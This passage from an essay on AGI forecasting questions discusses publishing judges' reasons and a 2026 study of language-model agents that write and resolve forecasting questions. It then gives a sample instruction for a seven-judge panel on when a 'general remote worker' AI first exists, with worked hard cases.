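Published reasons let forecasters check whether judges answered the right question. If three judges write that a system isn't AGI because it isn't conscious, and the criteria don't mention consciousness, readers can see that those judges added a requirement. Reasons also help people who write later questions. Parallel planned to add its council's verdicts to its public dictionary of AI terms so that the next question writer could see how judges had interpreted a phrase.

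If their reasons will be published, judges may choose an answer that is easy to defend over the one they think is right, especially if traders have money on the outcome. The reasons may also rely on confidential evidence. An author can reduce the pressure on judges by publishing the reasons without names after the final vote, although colleagues may still recognize one another's views.

Writing reasons need not take long. LEAP's experts explain their forecasts in an average of 92 words, and a judge could use the same space to identify the condition that decided their vote and the evidence for it. The 2019 council decided not to require reasons, which made membership less work but meant that readers could learn little from a verdict beyond Yes or No.

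### Language models as checkers and judges

A language model can search for evidence much more cheaply than a panel can. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used models both to write ordinary forecasting questions and to resolve them.

AI agents with web access turned 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions, and other agents checked each question's quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro then resolved each question, and one running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the answer if they weren't unanimous.

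A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 resolutions and found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolved about 95% of questions correctly and that about 96% were clear enough not to need voiding. With only 100 checks, the error rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 9.8%.

The 96% figure may slightly overstate the quality of the questions. Outside forecasters who read 149 of them rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Both figures could be right, because an ambiguous question can resolve without trouble if the ambiguous case never comes up. For comparison, Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical rate of voided questions at about 8%.

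The resolver was much worse at recognizing when to void a question. The human checker thought three of the 100 should be void, but the system had voided only one. The Gemini agents alone would have voided none in the whole set. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Three cases are too few to measure a rate, but a resolver that almost never voids questions is a poor choice for an AGI question with vague terms.

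Copies of a model add less to a panel than independent judges do, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 or more. When three judges each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

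The questions were also very unlike questions about AGI. The largest group, 22.5%, was about regulation and policy, and others covered markets, court cases and hurricanes. One asked whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of 2025. All were meant to resolve within about three months, and most concerned an official act or a published number. The filter kept only questions that a checking agent rated "very certainly" resolvable by another agent, so it would probably have rejected a question on whether AI can do most people's jobs.

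The study is therefore good evidence that models can check routine facts, but weak evidence that they can judge questions about AGI. Models have improved since Gemini 3 Pro and may well make fewer mistakes when searching. But a judge can't find out by searching whether "most work" includes physical work, because that is for the question's author to decide.

Models could still help a panel prepare by collecting published test results, listing the evidence for and against each condition, and checking that every quotation matches its source. An author could also use them to test the instructions before the question opens, by giving several models the same 20 invented cases and looking for disagreements. If the models disagree about whether an AI agent and the program it trained are one system, the author should define "system".

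One advantage of an AI model over a human judge is that a question's author can name a particular version and publish its prompt, so forecasters can try out hypothetical cases before they bet. But a model chosen in 2026 may no longer be available in 2035, and its developer may have a financial interest in the ruling. Companies could also write their announcements to persuade that model. For an AGI question, it is safer to have models prepare the evidence and people vote.

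### A model instruction

The following instruction is for a panel of seven judges. Its milestone is a "general remote worker", an AI that can replace remote employees in a wide range of jobs. This is only one possible meaning of AGI, and it excludes physical work by design.

> 1. Answer this question: "In which year from 2027 to 2035, if any, did a general remote worker first exist?" Its purpose is to learn when employers could replace remote staff with AI across many kinds of office work.
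> 2. A general remote worker is one AI system that can do at least eight of these ten jobs: bookkeeper, claims adjuster, customer service agent, graphic designer, market analyst, paralegal, recruiter, software developer, technical writer and translator. Programs count as one system if an employer can instruct and correct them as one worker.
> 3. The system can do a job if it could handle all the normal duties for three months, at least as well as the median remote employee with three years' experience. It must need no more supervision than that employee and cost no more than the employee's pay, adjusted for inflation.
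> 4. Use the duties, pay and standards of 2026. Give terms the meaning they had on January 1, 2027, and disregard later claims about what counts as AGI.
> 5. The system need not be on sale or in use. You may infer from shorter tests or closely related work that it can do a job.
> 6. Use only evidence published by June 30, 2036. An unreleased system counts only if an evaluator independent of its developer tested it. Ignore private knowledge.
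> 7. Count a job only if you are at least 75% sure that the system can do it. Doubt about the facts is not a reason to void the question.
> 8. If four judges agree that the text is unclear or does not cover a case, adopt by majority the reading that best serves the purpose in item 1. Do not add a requirement or change a number or a date.
> 9. Void the question only if five judges agree that neither the text nor its purpose gives an answer.
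> 10. Write down your answer, discuss the case once, then vote in secret. Give the first year in which a system met every condition, or "not by 2035". The official answer is the first year by which at least four judges say a general remote worker had existed, or "not by 2035" if there is no such year. Do not abstain.
> 11. Give your reasons in up to 150 words. The author will publish all votes and reasons together, without names.

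The first hard case is an in-house model, which a company finishes in September 2030 and doesn't release. From October to December, an independent evaluator tests it for three months on six of the jobs and for two weeks on two more. It performs well enough in those eight jobs but fails at the other two. The evaluator publishes the results in 2032. The company retrains the system before releasing it in May 2031, and by September employers have used the new version successfully in all eight jobs.

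Item 6 lets the panel consider the 2032 report. Without it, some judges might have ignored the report and considered only the released system. Item 5 makes the release date irrelevant. The remaining dispute is whether two-week tests show that the original system could have done those two jobs for three months. Its successor did them for that long, but retraining may be the reason. If four judges are at least 75% sure about both jobs and the other three aren't, the panel votes four to three for 2030 over 2031, and the official answer is 2030. If the rules required five votes, it would be 2031.

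In the second case, a system can do seven of the jobs in 2032, and the question's resolution depends on whether it can also work as a bookkeeper. Over three months, the median human bookkeeper makes 20 mistakes that cost the employer $100 each, or $2,000 in total. The system makes two mistakes that cost $5,000 each, or $10,000 in total. A judge would rule that the system does the job better than the median bookkeeper if they counted mistakes, but worse if they added up the cost.

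The words "at least as well" allow both readings, so the judges turn to item 8. Employers deciding whether to replace a bookkeeper would care more about losing $10,000 than about the number of mistakes, so comparing the cost of mistakes fits the question's purpose better. Comparing costs doesn't add a requirement, because "at least as well" has to refer to some measure of quality. The system doesn't qualify in 2032. If a new version in 2034 cuts the cost of its mistakes to $1,500 and meets the other conditions, the answer is 2034.

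A judge could reasonably object that the forecasters could not have known which measure the panel would use. The author can prevent this objection by adding a sentence to item 3 before the question opens: "Compare the total harm that mistakes would cause the employer, not the number of mistakes."
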